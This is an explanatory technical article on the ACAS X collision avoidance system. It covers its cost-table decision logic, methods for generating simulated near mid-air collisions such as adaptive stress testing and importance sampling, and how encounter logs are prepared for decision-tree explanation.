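# Explaining Simulated Near Mid-Air Collisions with Learned Decision Trees, and What the Explanations Add to the Assurance of ACAS X

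## What ACAS X does and why its near misses need explaining

An airborne collision avoidance system is an on-board computer that tracks nearby traffic and, when a collision threatens, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical rate. It is the last of three layers of protection. Route design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart, controllers and pilots separate the rest, and the on-board system acts in roughly the final minute before a possible collision if both have failed. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which has been in broad use since the mid-1990s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has backed a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), whose developers tested successive prototypes in millions of simulated encounters. Each encounter covers about 50 seconds of flight in which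 two or more aircraft come close to each other.

A small share of those encounters end in a near miss. A simulator can flag each one by measuring distances, but finding out what they have in common is much harder. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method, in which an expert goes through the records and sorts them by hand. Even one record takes a while to read because it mixes numbers that change over time (a vertical rate), yes-or-no values (whether the pilot is responding) and categories (which instruction is active). Hand sorting works for a small batch. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters for failures, found near misses in 18 and grouped those themselves. Sorting thousands by hand would take too much time and money.

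The 2017 group, from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposed a decision tree to do the sorting. Each branch of the tree tests whether a logical formula is true of the whole record. The formula converts to a sentence, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding".

### The terms of an encounter

The *ownship* is the aircraft being controlled, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it has to avoid. The intruder may or may not carry its own collision avoidance system. The *closest point of approach* (CPA) is the moment when the two aircraft are closest together.

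Both TCAS and ACAS X issue warnings at two levels. A *traffic advisory* (TA) alerts the pilot to nearby traffic and helps the pilot find it by eye, but calls for no manoeuvre. A *resolution advisory* (RA) is an instruction to manoeuvre, typically issued 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. On airliners, RAs are purely vertical. The mildest only restrict the pilot ("do not climb"), while those that require a climb or descent usually specify 1,500 feet per minute. The system can later strengthen such an RA to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction.

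A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. It is a convenient stand-in for a collision because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review of the field by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), puts the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten. Most of the events that a tree trained on NMACs describes would therefore have been misses.

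The *risk ratio* is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. In earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut collision risk by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both crews followed their RAs. If the same factors hold for NMACs, the risk ratios are roughly 0.125 and 0.016.

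### Rules in TCAS, costs in ACAS X

The TCAS logic is a large set of hand-written if-then rules. It first projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity, and issues a TA or an RA if the time to CPA and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. To choose an RA, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at CPA. It then projects the available advisories in that direction and selects the mildest one that gives enough separation.

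Katz and colleagues work through a case with a required separation of 400 feet. Descending gives more room than climbing, so the candidate instructions are to limit the climb to 500 feet per minute, stop climbing, descend at 1,500 feet per minute or descend at 2,500 feet per minute. The pilot gets the instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute because it is the mildest that achieves the required separation. Further rules cover poor tracking data, strengthening and reversals, among other things.

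A weakness of this approach is that it relies on a single projected future, which is wrong if a pilot flies against the RA, as one crew did over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 when air traffic control gave a conflicting instruction. The rules also produced more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and they were difficult to fix because changing one could shift collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict.

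ACAS X replaces most of that logic with a table of numbers. For each situation, and for each advisory the system could issue, the table holds an expected cost, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest. The developers computed the table in advance from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- **States.** For vertical advisories, a state consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation.
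- **Actions.** These are the available RAs, plus no advisory.
- **Transitions.** Probabilities describe where each action leads. The intruder accelerates at random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot's reaction time is random too.
- **Costs.** A collision state carries a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA carries a small one.

Dynamic programming then fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment when horizontal separation is lost and stepping away from it. The cost of action *a* in state *s* is

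Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. Each entry therefore already allows for the best decisions the system could make later. TCAS has no counterpart to this: its projections test one manoeuvre against one future.

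The table accounts for uncertainty about what will happen next. During flight, the system must also account for uncertainty about the current state. The tracking software supplies a *belief*, a set of possible states with a weight on each, and the system uses those weights to average the table's costs for each advisory before comparing the advisories.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and converging, perhaps half a minute from meeting. An NMAC carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an RA a penalty of 1. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

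If the ownship climbs now, the intruder still has time to drift up or down. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the chance of an NMAC is 8% if the intruder drifts up and 1% if it drifts down. The expected cost of climbing is 1 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 10 = 46 points. By symmetry, descending also costs 46. Now suppose the system waits five seconds. By then the intruder has begun to move one way, and an RA in the other direction leaves a 2% chance of an NMAC. The expected cost is then 1 + 20 = 21 points, so waiting is better even though it uses up time.

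The same thing happens in the optimised logic. When Katz and colleagues plot the best action for a simplified version with three actions, the region where the system should alert has a notch in its early edge, around equal altitude. There the best action is no advisory until it becomes clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. A second notch appears just before the collision, because neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it by then and an RA would only add the penalty for alerting.

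Now suppose the intruder's altitude is uncertain, and the tracker puts 70% of the weight on "same altitude" and 30% on "200 feet above". A few seconds later, new measurements shift the weights to 20% and 80%. For simplicity, the costs for each state stay the same.

| Action | Cost at same altitude | Cost with intruder 200 ft above | Average, 70/30 belief | Average, 20/80 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
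| Climb | 46 | 90 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Descend | 46 | 4 | 33.4 | **12.4** |
| No advisory yet | 21 | 14 | **18.9** | 15.4 |

At first, issuing no advisory has the lowest average cost. After the update, the descent does, and the pilot hears an RA. The real system also interpolates between table entries and adds further costs during flight. One of these discourages descents near the ground. Another is large enough to rule out any RA that would send both aircraft in the same direction when the other aircraft has already chosen its direction.

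### Why nobody can read the table like a rulebook

An engineer can find out why TCAS told a pilot to descend by following the rules that fired. With ACAS X, the engineer can trace the advice only to a comparison of costs, such as 12.4 against 15.4. The 12.4 is an average over possible present states, and each cost in that average summarizes a very large number of possible futures. No entry in the cost table contains a reason of the kind found in a rule ("the intruder is above, so go down").

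The contrast has limits. The TCAS rules are readable one at a time, but their combined effect was obscure enough that small changes needed extensive analysis. The table can also be partly understood by fixing all but two of the variables and plotting the best action across the other two, which reveals the notches. However, such a plot shows the recommended action at one instant, whereas an NMAC results from a whole encounter, with many successive look-ups on board two aircraft, two pilots who react late, and whatever manoeuvres they were flying before the first RA.

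The decision trees explain encounters using logs of simulated flights, each labeled NMAC or no NMAC. They don't use the table. For their stress tests, Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of ACAS X from the FAA, which hid its internal state. They found one pattern by eye: in several NMACs, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an RA was issued but before the pilot began to respond, so a climb that made sense when issued started from below the intruder. An engineer can use such a pattern to decide which circumstances to investigate, but it doesn't identify a faulty table entry, and there may not be one.

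### How many near misses remain

ACAS X does better than TCAS in simulation. The stress-testing paper reprints results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory studies that compare TCAS version 7.1 with a 2018 prototype, ACAS Xa 0.10.3, on three sets of encounters. The first set comes from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM), a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data. The other two are labeled SAVAL and SA01. The reductions below are recomputed from the probabilities.

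| Encounter set | Encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS v7.1 | NMAC probability, ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Reduction, recomputed | Reduction, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.96% | 19.57% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.83% | 16.82% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54.38% | 54.37% |

Rounding explains the small differences in the last two rows but not the one in the first row, because the printed probabilities can only give a figure between 19.92% and 20.00%. The error in the first row slightly understates the improvement.

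These probabilities are per simulated encounter, and every encounter in the sets already has two aircraft close together, so they don't directly measure risk per flight. The reductions are relative to TCAS, so they are not risk ratios, which compare against an aircraft with no system. The sets also differ greatly in difficulty, with an NMAC about a hundred times as likely in SA01 as in LLCEM. The 54% reduction, by far the largest of the three, comes from the smallest set.

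ACAS Xa also interrupted pilots less often. On another set of 293,101 encounters, alerts fell from 252,656 to 121,267 and reversals from 1,029 to 556. A designer could easily reduce NMACs by alerting more often, so reducing both NMACs and alerts is a greater improvement than reducing either alone.

Many near misses remain. If every encounter counts equally, ACAS Xa's rate implies about 27,000 NMACs on SAVAL and about 1,000 on LLCEM. No redesign will bring the number to zero, because better logic cannot remove three causes that Lee and colleagues give: sensor noise, the pilot's delay in responding, and the need to keep alerts rare enough for pilots to accept. Some of the remaining NMACs may be unavoidable for those reasons while others point to problems the developers could fix, and counting NMACs does not separate the two kinds.

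### The variants, and where they stand in late 2026

ACAS X is a family of systems. ACAS Xa is the direct replacement for TCAS on large aircraft and is the version compared above. ACAS Xo extends Xa to special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the ordinary logic would alert too often. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and can issue turns as well as climbs and descents. ACAS sXu does the same for small uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

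Regulators now allow Xa, but so far no one has adopted it. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the FAA's equipment approval standard for Xa and Xo took effect in February 2020. According to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), no manufacturer had applied for approval more than three years later, although US operating rules already allowed Xa in place of TCAS. The FAA has since revised the standard. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) has let airliners carry Xa instead of the current system since 10 March 2025.

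Aviation International News (2026) reported in August that Xa systems were still not deployed. Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told the magazine that he expected Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040, because the requirement will apply only to entirely new aircraft types. ACSS plans to certify Xu equipment in 2027 and Xr around 2029.

Political pressure could bring Xa into service sooner. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people, at an altitude so low that TCAS by design gives no RAs. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2026), has since urged the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and to study whether Xa could safely alert at lower altitudes. It also wants Xr on all rotorcraft in the busiest airport airspace once a standard for Xr exists.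 Two bills before Congress, the ALERT and ROTOR Acts, address parts of this. No airline has yet flown Xa in regular service, so engineers can learn how it fails only from simulations and test flights.

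## Producing simulated encounters that contain near misses

NMACs for study have to come from a simulator. Katz and colleagues explain that test crews fly a small number of planned encounters, in geometries that keep the aircraft safely apart. For the decision-tree study, Lee and colleagues had 10,000 simulated encounters from the development of ACAS X, and 863 of them were NMACs. Collecting that many takes either millions of ordinary simulations or a method that steers the simulator towards failure. The choice determines whether proportions in the records match those in real traffic.

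### The simulator, part by part

The simulator that Lee and colleagues used for their stress tests runs for at most 50 one-second steps. The initial state consists of each aircraft's position, velocity and heading. In each step, each aircraft's sensors measure the situation, its collision avoidance software decides whether to issue an RA, its pilot chooses a command, and a model of the aircraft's dynamics calculates its position one second later. The sensors measure the new positions in the next step.

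The sensor model supplies the ownship's altitude, height above ground, vertical rate and heading, along with the intruder's straight-line distance, bearing and relative altitude. These noise-free measurements go to the compiled ACAS X library. Both aircraft carry identical copies of the library, and when one copy issues an RA, it also sends the other aircraft a coordination message. The dynamics model then updates airspeed, position, altitude, roll, pitch and heading.

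The pilot model combines the pilot's *intent* with a deterministic response rule. The intent is what the pilot would do without an RA, and consists of a series of speed changes, turns and vertical rates drawn at random from a statistical model of US traffic. Under the response rule, every pilot obeys every RA perfectly, five seconds after the first RA and three seconds after any later one, except that the pilot skips the first RA if a second comes within two seconds of it. During the first delay the pilot carries on as intended, and during later ones the pilot keeps following the previous RA.

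Suppose that at second 20 ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, and at second 27 it tells the pilot to descend instead. The pilot continues on the original path until second 25, climbs until second 30, and then descends. If the aircraft was already descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it loses another 125 feet in the five seconds before the pilot responds to the first instruction. That is more than the 100-foot vertical limit in the definition of an NMAC.

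Once the initial state is set, pilot intent is the only source of randomness in these tests. When a pilot responds to an RA, the aircraft's vertical rate follows the RA, but its turns and speed changes stay random.

### Drawing an encounter from radar statistics

The starting positions and the pilots' intent come from LLCEM, the Lincoln Laboratory model of US traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how the model was built. "Correlated" means that at least one of the two aircraft is in contact with air traffic control, so a controller may already have influenced both flight paths.

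The team took nine months of data from more than 120 radars, starting in December 2007, and looked for pairs of aircraft close enough to be relevant to a collision avoidance system. A coarse filter found 5.2 million candidates. The team then removed poor-quality tracks, pairs in which both aircraft were flying under visual rules, formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and encounters in special-use airspace. That left 411,867 encounters. Nearly half took place between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, and about 90% below 10,000 feet.

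The team fitted two Bayesian networks to these encounters. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a probability table that can depend on the values of other variables. Drawing each variable after the ones it depends on gives realistic combinations. Drawing the variables independently could produce an aircraft that climbs steeply and turns hard at the same time.

The first network sets up the encounter, starting with the altitude layer and then drawing the airspace class, the aircraft types, their speeds and initial manoeuvres, and finally the geometry at CPA. In the lowest altitude layer, for example, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The team adds one to the count for each of the four airspace classes so no class has zero probability. The chance of drawing Class B is then 22,505 / 197,964, or 11.4%.

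The second network takes the altitude layer and both aircraft's current turn rates and vertical rates, and gives probabilities for those rates one second later. Sampling from these probabilities second by second produces the whole sequence of manoeuvres. This improved on earlier models, which allowed only one vertical acceleration per encounter. The networks use ranges of values, such as a climb of 400 to 1,000 feet per minute, and the software picks a specific value within each range.

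The first network specifies where the aircraft should be at CPA, so the software must work out where they start. It simulates each aircraft's manoeuvres separately, then shifts and rotates the two tracks so that, if no collision avoidance system intervenes, the aircraft reach the required geometry at CPA, normally 40 seconds after the start.

To check the result, the team compared 10,000 generated encounters with the radar data on features that are not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.42% of the generated encounters and 12.46% of the observed ones. Slow-closing encounters, in which the aircraft are already near each other 40 seconds before CPA, made up 0.56% of the generated set and 0.34% of the observed one. The team considered both results realistic, but the second match is weaker. Slow-closing encounters were almost two-thirds more common in the generated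 set, and they make TCAS less effective.

### Sampling until failures appear

The simplest way to obtain NMACs is *direct Monte Carlo* simulation, which means drawing encounters from the model, simulating them all, and keeping those that end in an NMAC. The fraction kept is an unbiased estimate of the probability of an NMAC per encounter. Multiplying it by the rate of encounters, which Kochenderfer and colleagues put at roughly one per 48 flight hours, gives an estimated rate of NMACs per flight hour.

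The drawback is cost. At the LLCEM rate of ACAS Xa 0.10.3, 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, collecting 863 NMACs would take about

863 / 0.0001744 ≈ 4.9 million simulations.

A large laboratory can do that, and the LLCEM comparison with TCAS was even larger. But developers have to repeat the work whenever the design changes, and each improvement in safety makes failures rarer. Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate would take billions of simulations.

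*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered one, the estimate from N simulations is

P(NMAC) ≈ (1/N) Σ f(x) · p(x) / q(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of encounters have a small planned miss distance, and an analyst draws from that group half the time. Each NMAC in the group then counts as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of an NMAC. If nearly all NMACs belong to this group, collecting 863 takes about 99,000 simulations instead of 4.9 million. But if the analyst has guessed wrong and an NMAC comes from the other 99% of encounters, it counts as 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and so affects the estimate as much as 99 NMACs from the group. Katz and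 colleagues point to the *cross-entropy method* as a systematic way to choose q. It adjusts the sampling distribution over several rounds, using the results of each round to shift the next towards failures.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this task from finding any failure and from estimating the probability of failure, for which Monte Carlo and importance sampling are used.

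Probability matters to the search because a simulator can almost always reach some failure. For example, one aircraft can swerve into another too late for any advisory to prevent the collision. A search that ignored probability could return many such cases, from which developers would learn little.

Let xₜ be the random disturbance at second t (here, the pilots' intended commands) and sₜ the state of the simulation. AST looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

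p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), subject to the encounter ending in an NMAC.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The program plays the part of the environment and tries to make ACAS X fail. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus, R, if the encounter ends in an NMAC;
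- a penalty equal to the miss distance, d, if the encounter ends without one;
- the logarithm of p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that reach an NMAC, the most likely one has the highest total. The miss-distance penalty guides the search before it has found any NMAC, because a miss of 600 feet scores better than a miss of 6,000 feet.

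The bonus has to be large enough to rank paths that end in an NMAC above those that don't. Suppose one path ends in an NMAC and has a total log likelihood of −200. Another path is much more likely, with a total of −20, but the aircraft miss each other by 110 feet, which lowers its score to −130. Without a bonus, the second path would score higher, so the bonus must exceed 70 to reverse the order.

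Miss distance is also an imperfect guide, because the NMAC zone is wide and flat. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 450 feet apart are in an NMAC. If one is directly above the other with 110 feet between them, they are much closer together but not in an NMAC.

### Steering a simulator whose state is hidden

A search program normally needs to return to a promising moment and try something different. This one could not save and reload a situation because the ACAS X library does not expose its state, so it controlled the simulator's random numbers instead.

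A computer's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The search program chooses a new seed for each simulated second. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' commands, advances by one second, and returns the likelihood of the draw, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to second 12 of an earlier run, the program restarts the encounter and replays the first 12 seeds. The program therefore doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, and the list of seeds is enough to reproduce a failure.

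The search algorithm is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the choices tried so far. Each point in the tree is a history of seeds. One iteration works as follows:

1. Starting from the initial state, the program decides at each known point whether to reuse a seed it has tried there or to add a new one.
2. When it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for having had few tries.
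3. When it arrives at a history that is not in the tree, it adds that history and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It uses the total reward to update the averages along the path, and saves the path if it is the best so far.

The decision in step 1 needs a rule because there are so many possible seeds that the program could keep trying new ones and never learn which of the old ones were good. *Progressive widening* allows a new seed only while the number already tried at that point is below k·N^α, where N is the number of visits to the point. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85. A point can therefore have about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, when each seed has been tried about six times on average.

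Seeds 1,001 and 1,002 may produce unrelated manoeuvres, so the program cannot make a turn a little tighter by slightly adjusting a good seed, and can only draw another one.

### What the search found with two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 initial states from LLCEM and ran 2,000 search iterations from each, using an earlier prototype of ACAS Xa (version 0.8.5). The search returned the best path it found from each start, and 18 of these paths contained an NMAC. The results for the other 82 starts are inconclusive, because an NMAC may be impossible from those starts or the search may have missed one.

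The find rate alone doesn't show that searching is better than sampling, because the experiment used 200,000 simulated flights, and 200,000 new encounters would contain about 35 NMACs at the LLCEM rate for the later prototype. A more direct comparison gave AST and direct Monte Carlo the same 100 starts and the same computing time on a laptop. AST found more NMACs as the time limit increased, while Monte Carlo found none at any limit. This is strong evidence in favour of AST for searching from a given start, but weaker evidence about the best way to build a large collection of NMACs, because Monte Carlo was limited to the same 100 starts and the comparison left out importance sampling.

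The result also suggests the LLCEM rate doesn't apply to this simulator. Either the time limits allowed far fewer than 200,000 flights, or NMACs are rarer when sensors are perfect and every pilot complies.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for searching for the most likely failure. It can reveal a weakness that developers can fix, and its probability is an upper bound on that of any other failure. The bound holds only if the search finds the true maximum, and they acknowledge that AST can converge to a local one. Even a correct bound applies only to single paths, and a million unlikely paths can add up to a substantial risk.

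The likelihoods that AST attaches to its results need similar caution. One NMAC in the experiment has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The size of a density depends on the units, so this figure can't be read as a probability. If vertical rate is a continuous variable, switching from feet per minute to feet per second multiplies the density by 60 for every step at which a vertical rate is drawn. Lee and colleagues treat the density as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) argue in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the value is not meaningful even for comparing failures, and that readers can easily mistake it for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

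### Why shares in the output are not rates

AST gives a tree learner a sample that is distorted in two ways. NMACs made up 18% of the records in the two-aircraft experiment, roughly a thousand times the LLCEM rate. The records without an NMAC also represent ordinary flights poorly, since each is the best result of a search that was trying to bring the aircraft together.

The second distortion affects the mix of failures, and it is harder to notice. Suppose an encounter can fail in two ways. The first is a single path with a probability of 3 in a million. The second has 1,000 variants, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, which makes 100 in a million altogether. In a direct sample, about 97% of the failures would be of the second kind. AST would return the first, because it is the likeliest single path. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats each path as having a probability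 of its own.)

Even if a leaf of the tree contains 30% of the NMACs that AST found, that kind may not make up 30% of NMACs in the airspace. The leaf can still describe a real way for the system to fail, which a developer can investigate. But to rank the categories by how often they would occur, the developer needs a direct sample, or an importance sample whose records keep their weights.

The same caution applies to the 10,000 encounters in the decision-tree study. NMACs occurred in 8.6% of them, about 500 times the LLCEM rate for ACAS Xa 0.10.3, so the encounters do not appear to be a representative sample of US traffic.

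### Methods that aim for a spread of failures

AST also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Lipkis and Agogino of NASA explain that, given enough training, its top results from one starting point will all be minor variations on the best one. Running it from many starting points adds some variety, but each search doesn't use results from the others.

An alternative is to train a *failure policy*, a neural network that takes any simulation state and outputs the most likely disturbance that leads towards failure. Because training covers many starting states, one network can learn several kinds of failure. Importance sampling around the policy's outputs then estimates the failure probability.

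Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a toy problem in which an aircraft drifts in gusty wind on its way to a runway and does nothing to correct its course. The true probability of missing the runway is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so direct Monte Carlo would need more than a trillion runs to see one failure. With 25,000 training runs and 10 million further samples, the method gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low. The standard error was 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, so an interval of three standard errors either side of the estimate includes zero. Lipkis and Agogino warn that incomplete training consistently leads to underestimates, which in a safety case would make the system look safer than it is. The policy also learns only the more likely failure from each starting state, so it can still miss some kinds of failure.

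In slides on the same work, Lipkis and Agogino report that a failure policy for ACAS sXu, the version for small uncrewed aircraft, produced a failure in 97% of attempts. This figure measures how well the policy provokes failures, not how often ACAS sXu fails. The test used a danger zone of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, which is smaller than the usual NMAC.

Other researchers sample from the whole distribution of failures instead of searching for a maximum, so that each failing path appears in proportion to its probability. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treats this as Bayesian inference about which disturbances probably led to a failure, given that one occurred. In simulations of robots and power grids, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) found that sampling predicted failures better than adversarial optimisation did. The sampling converged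 more than twice as fast when the simulator provided gradients (how the outcome changes with each small change in the disturbance), but a compiled library such as ACAS X does not provide them.

Samplers can also get stuck in one group of failures and never reach the others. *RADIUM* (2024), a robotics method, addresses this by starting from a distribution that is easy to sample and moving gradually towards the distribution of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. Training repeatedly moves the model's output closer to the distribution of failures. The method treats the system under test as a black box, so it seems better suited to ACAS X than methods that need gradients.

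*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) provides a check on this approach by comparing more than 1,000 generated failures per driving scenario with failures from direct Monte Carlo. The diffusion model scored 0.89 on density, a measure of how well the samples match the true failures, and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. The cross-entropy method produced too many unrealistic or unlikely failures. The diffusion model's coverage of the true failures was 0.80, and the few it missed involved rare, abnormal steering after a collision.

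Samples of this kind would clearly be better for a tree learner, because the size of a category would then approximate its share of all failures. But the evidence so far comes from driving, robotics and other control problems, not from encounters between airliners. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues still present AST as the automatic way to find the most likely failures of a collision avoidance system.

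### AdaStress

AdaStress, an open-source package from NASA's Ames Research Center written in Julia, can run such a search. According to its JuliaHub page, it works with two kinds of simulator. In a *black-box* simulator, the random variables are hidden, and AdaStress controls the simulator through seeds, the method used in the ACAS X tests. In a *gray-box* simulator, AdaStress chooses the disturbances directly. The package includes a worked example for aircraft collision avoidance.

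The documentation for NASA's *AdaStress* lists four search methods. Monte Carlo search and Monte Carlo tree search return individual failures and keep the ten best by default. Q-learning and soft actor-critic, two other reinforcement learning methods, return a failure policy. It also gives a rule of thumb for setting the bonus R. If disturbances follow a bell curve, a value five standard deviations from the mean lowers the log likelihood by 12.5. Over 30 steps the reduction totals 375, so a bonus of 375 allows the search to choose disturbances that extreme at every step if they lead to a failure.

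NASA's software catalogue describes AdaStress as a combination of AST, which searches for failures, and the grammar-based decision tree, which explains them. The analysis section of the AdaStress documentation doesn't mention the tree and covers only an experimental technique for checking failure policies. A team that wants to repeat the whole process should therefore confirm that it has the tree learner before it starts generating failures.

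## Preparing the records and writing the grammar

The 10,000 encounters used to train the decision trees came from stress tests of ACAS X prototype 0.9.8. Before training, the team had to remove the part of each log that reveals whether an NMAC occurred and decide what kinds of statements the trees could use to describe the rest.

### Two versions of the data

A record is a grid with one row for each attribute and one column for each of the 50 simulated seconds, plus a label of NMAC or no NMAC. The attributes are numeric, Boolean (true or false at each second) or categorical. They cover the motion of both aircraft, the pilots' commands, and the status and output of each collision avoidance system.

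Lee and colleagues wrote up the study in 2017 and published a revised version under the same title at a conference in 2018. The two versions differ in ways that matter to anyone repeating or auditing the work.

| | 2017 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters (NMACs) | 10,000 (863) | 10,000 (863) |
| Attributes per record | 38 | 77 |
| Values per full record | 1,900 | 3,850 |
| ACAS X prototype | Number not given | 0.9.8 |
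| Final seconds removed | Yes, from five seconds before CPA | Not mentioned |
| NMAC categories described | All six, with their rules | Three, in prose |

The matching counts suggest that both versions use the same simulations and that the second has more logged attributes for each. Neither version lists its attributes, so it isn't clear what the additional ones are. Only the 2017 version gives the complete rules, so they come from a tree built with 38 attributes available.

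### Removing the final seconds

Whether an encounter counts as an NMAC depends on horizontal and vertical separation, and the log contains both. A tree that gets the whole log will therefore test for the definition of an NMAC, a single test that sorts all 10,000 encounters correctly but from which developers learn nothing.

This problem is generally called *label leakage*. It occurs when the data include information about the target that would not legitimately be available at the time of prediction, a formal definition that *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits to Kaufman and colleagues. The ACAS X team was not making predictions in flight, so it had to choose an artificial "time of prediction". For every encounter, with or without an NMAC, the team found the CPA and kept only the data up to five seconds before it. Lee and colleagues call five seconds a good balance, but they give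 no results for other cutoffs.

The cut hides more of the outcome when the aircraft are closing quickly. Two aircraft that close at 800 feet per second are still 4,000 feet apart when the record ends. If their vertical rates differ by 50 feet per second, the altitude gap can change by 250 feet in the missing five seconds, so the record doesn't directly give the tree the final separation. In a slow overtake, aircraft that close at less than 100 feet per second (about 60 knots) on paths that nearly meet are already within 500 feet of each other horizontally when the record ends. If they are also at about the same altitude, the NMAC begins before the record ends, and the record still contains some of the answer.

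A longer cut would deal with most of those cases, but it would also delete causes and some pilot responses. In one near miss that Lee and colleagues plot, an aircraft's climb rate jumps at second 34, at the edge of the record, and the NMAC follows at second 39. A seven-second cut would have removed the jump. Because pilots take five seconds to react to a first RA, the record shows the reaction only if the RA came at least ten seconds before CPA. With a ten-second cut, the RA would have to come at least fifteen seconds before. In the rules, "pilot 2 never responds" therefore means only that pilot 2 had not responded by five seconds before CPA.

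A shorter cut would keep more of the late manoeuvring, but two seconds before CPA the vertical separation is usually close to its final value, so the tree would again learn little more than that the aircraft came close.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they predict deaths from hospital records. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper about clinical notes, recommends routinely reporting results both without the final 24 hours of records and without the final 48. It also calls this truncation crude, because the last day or two may contain the most important signals. The equivalent for aircraft would be to learn trees with, say, the final three, five, seven and ten seconds removed, and see which rules remain.

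Leaving the leak in on purpose is another useful check. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* describes a control run that kept data from after the outcome, and the model scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A tree trained on uncut encounters should likewise recover the definition of an NMAC almost immediately. If it doesn't, something else is wrong, such as a missing separation attribute.

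The team probably made the same cut in 2018, although the conference version's account of the data doesn't mention one. The best learning method in that version classified 95.87% of encounters correctly, averaged over 20 trials, whereas one short test would have classified all of them if the data still included the final seconds. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the accuracy would also fall short of 100% if the learner had no attribute for horizontal separation. Lee and colleagues also describe NMACs in which a pilot starts to comply only within five seconds of the near miss, which matches the 2017 boundary.

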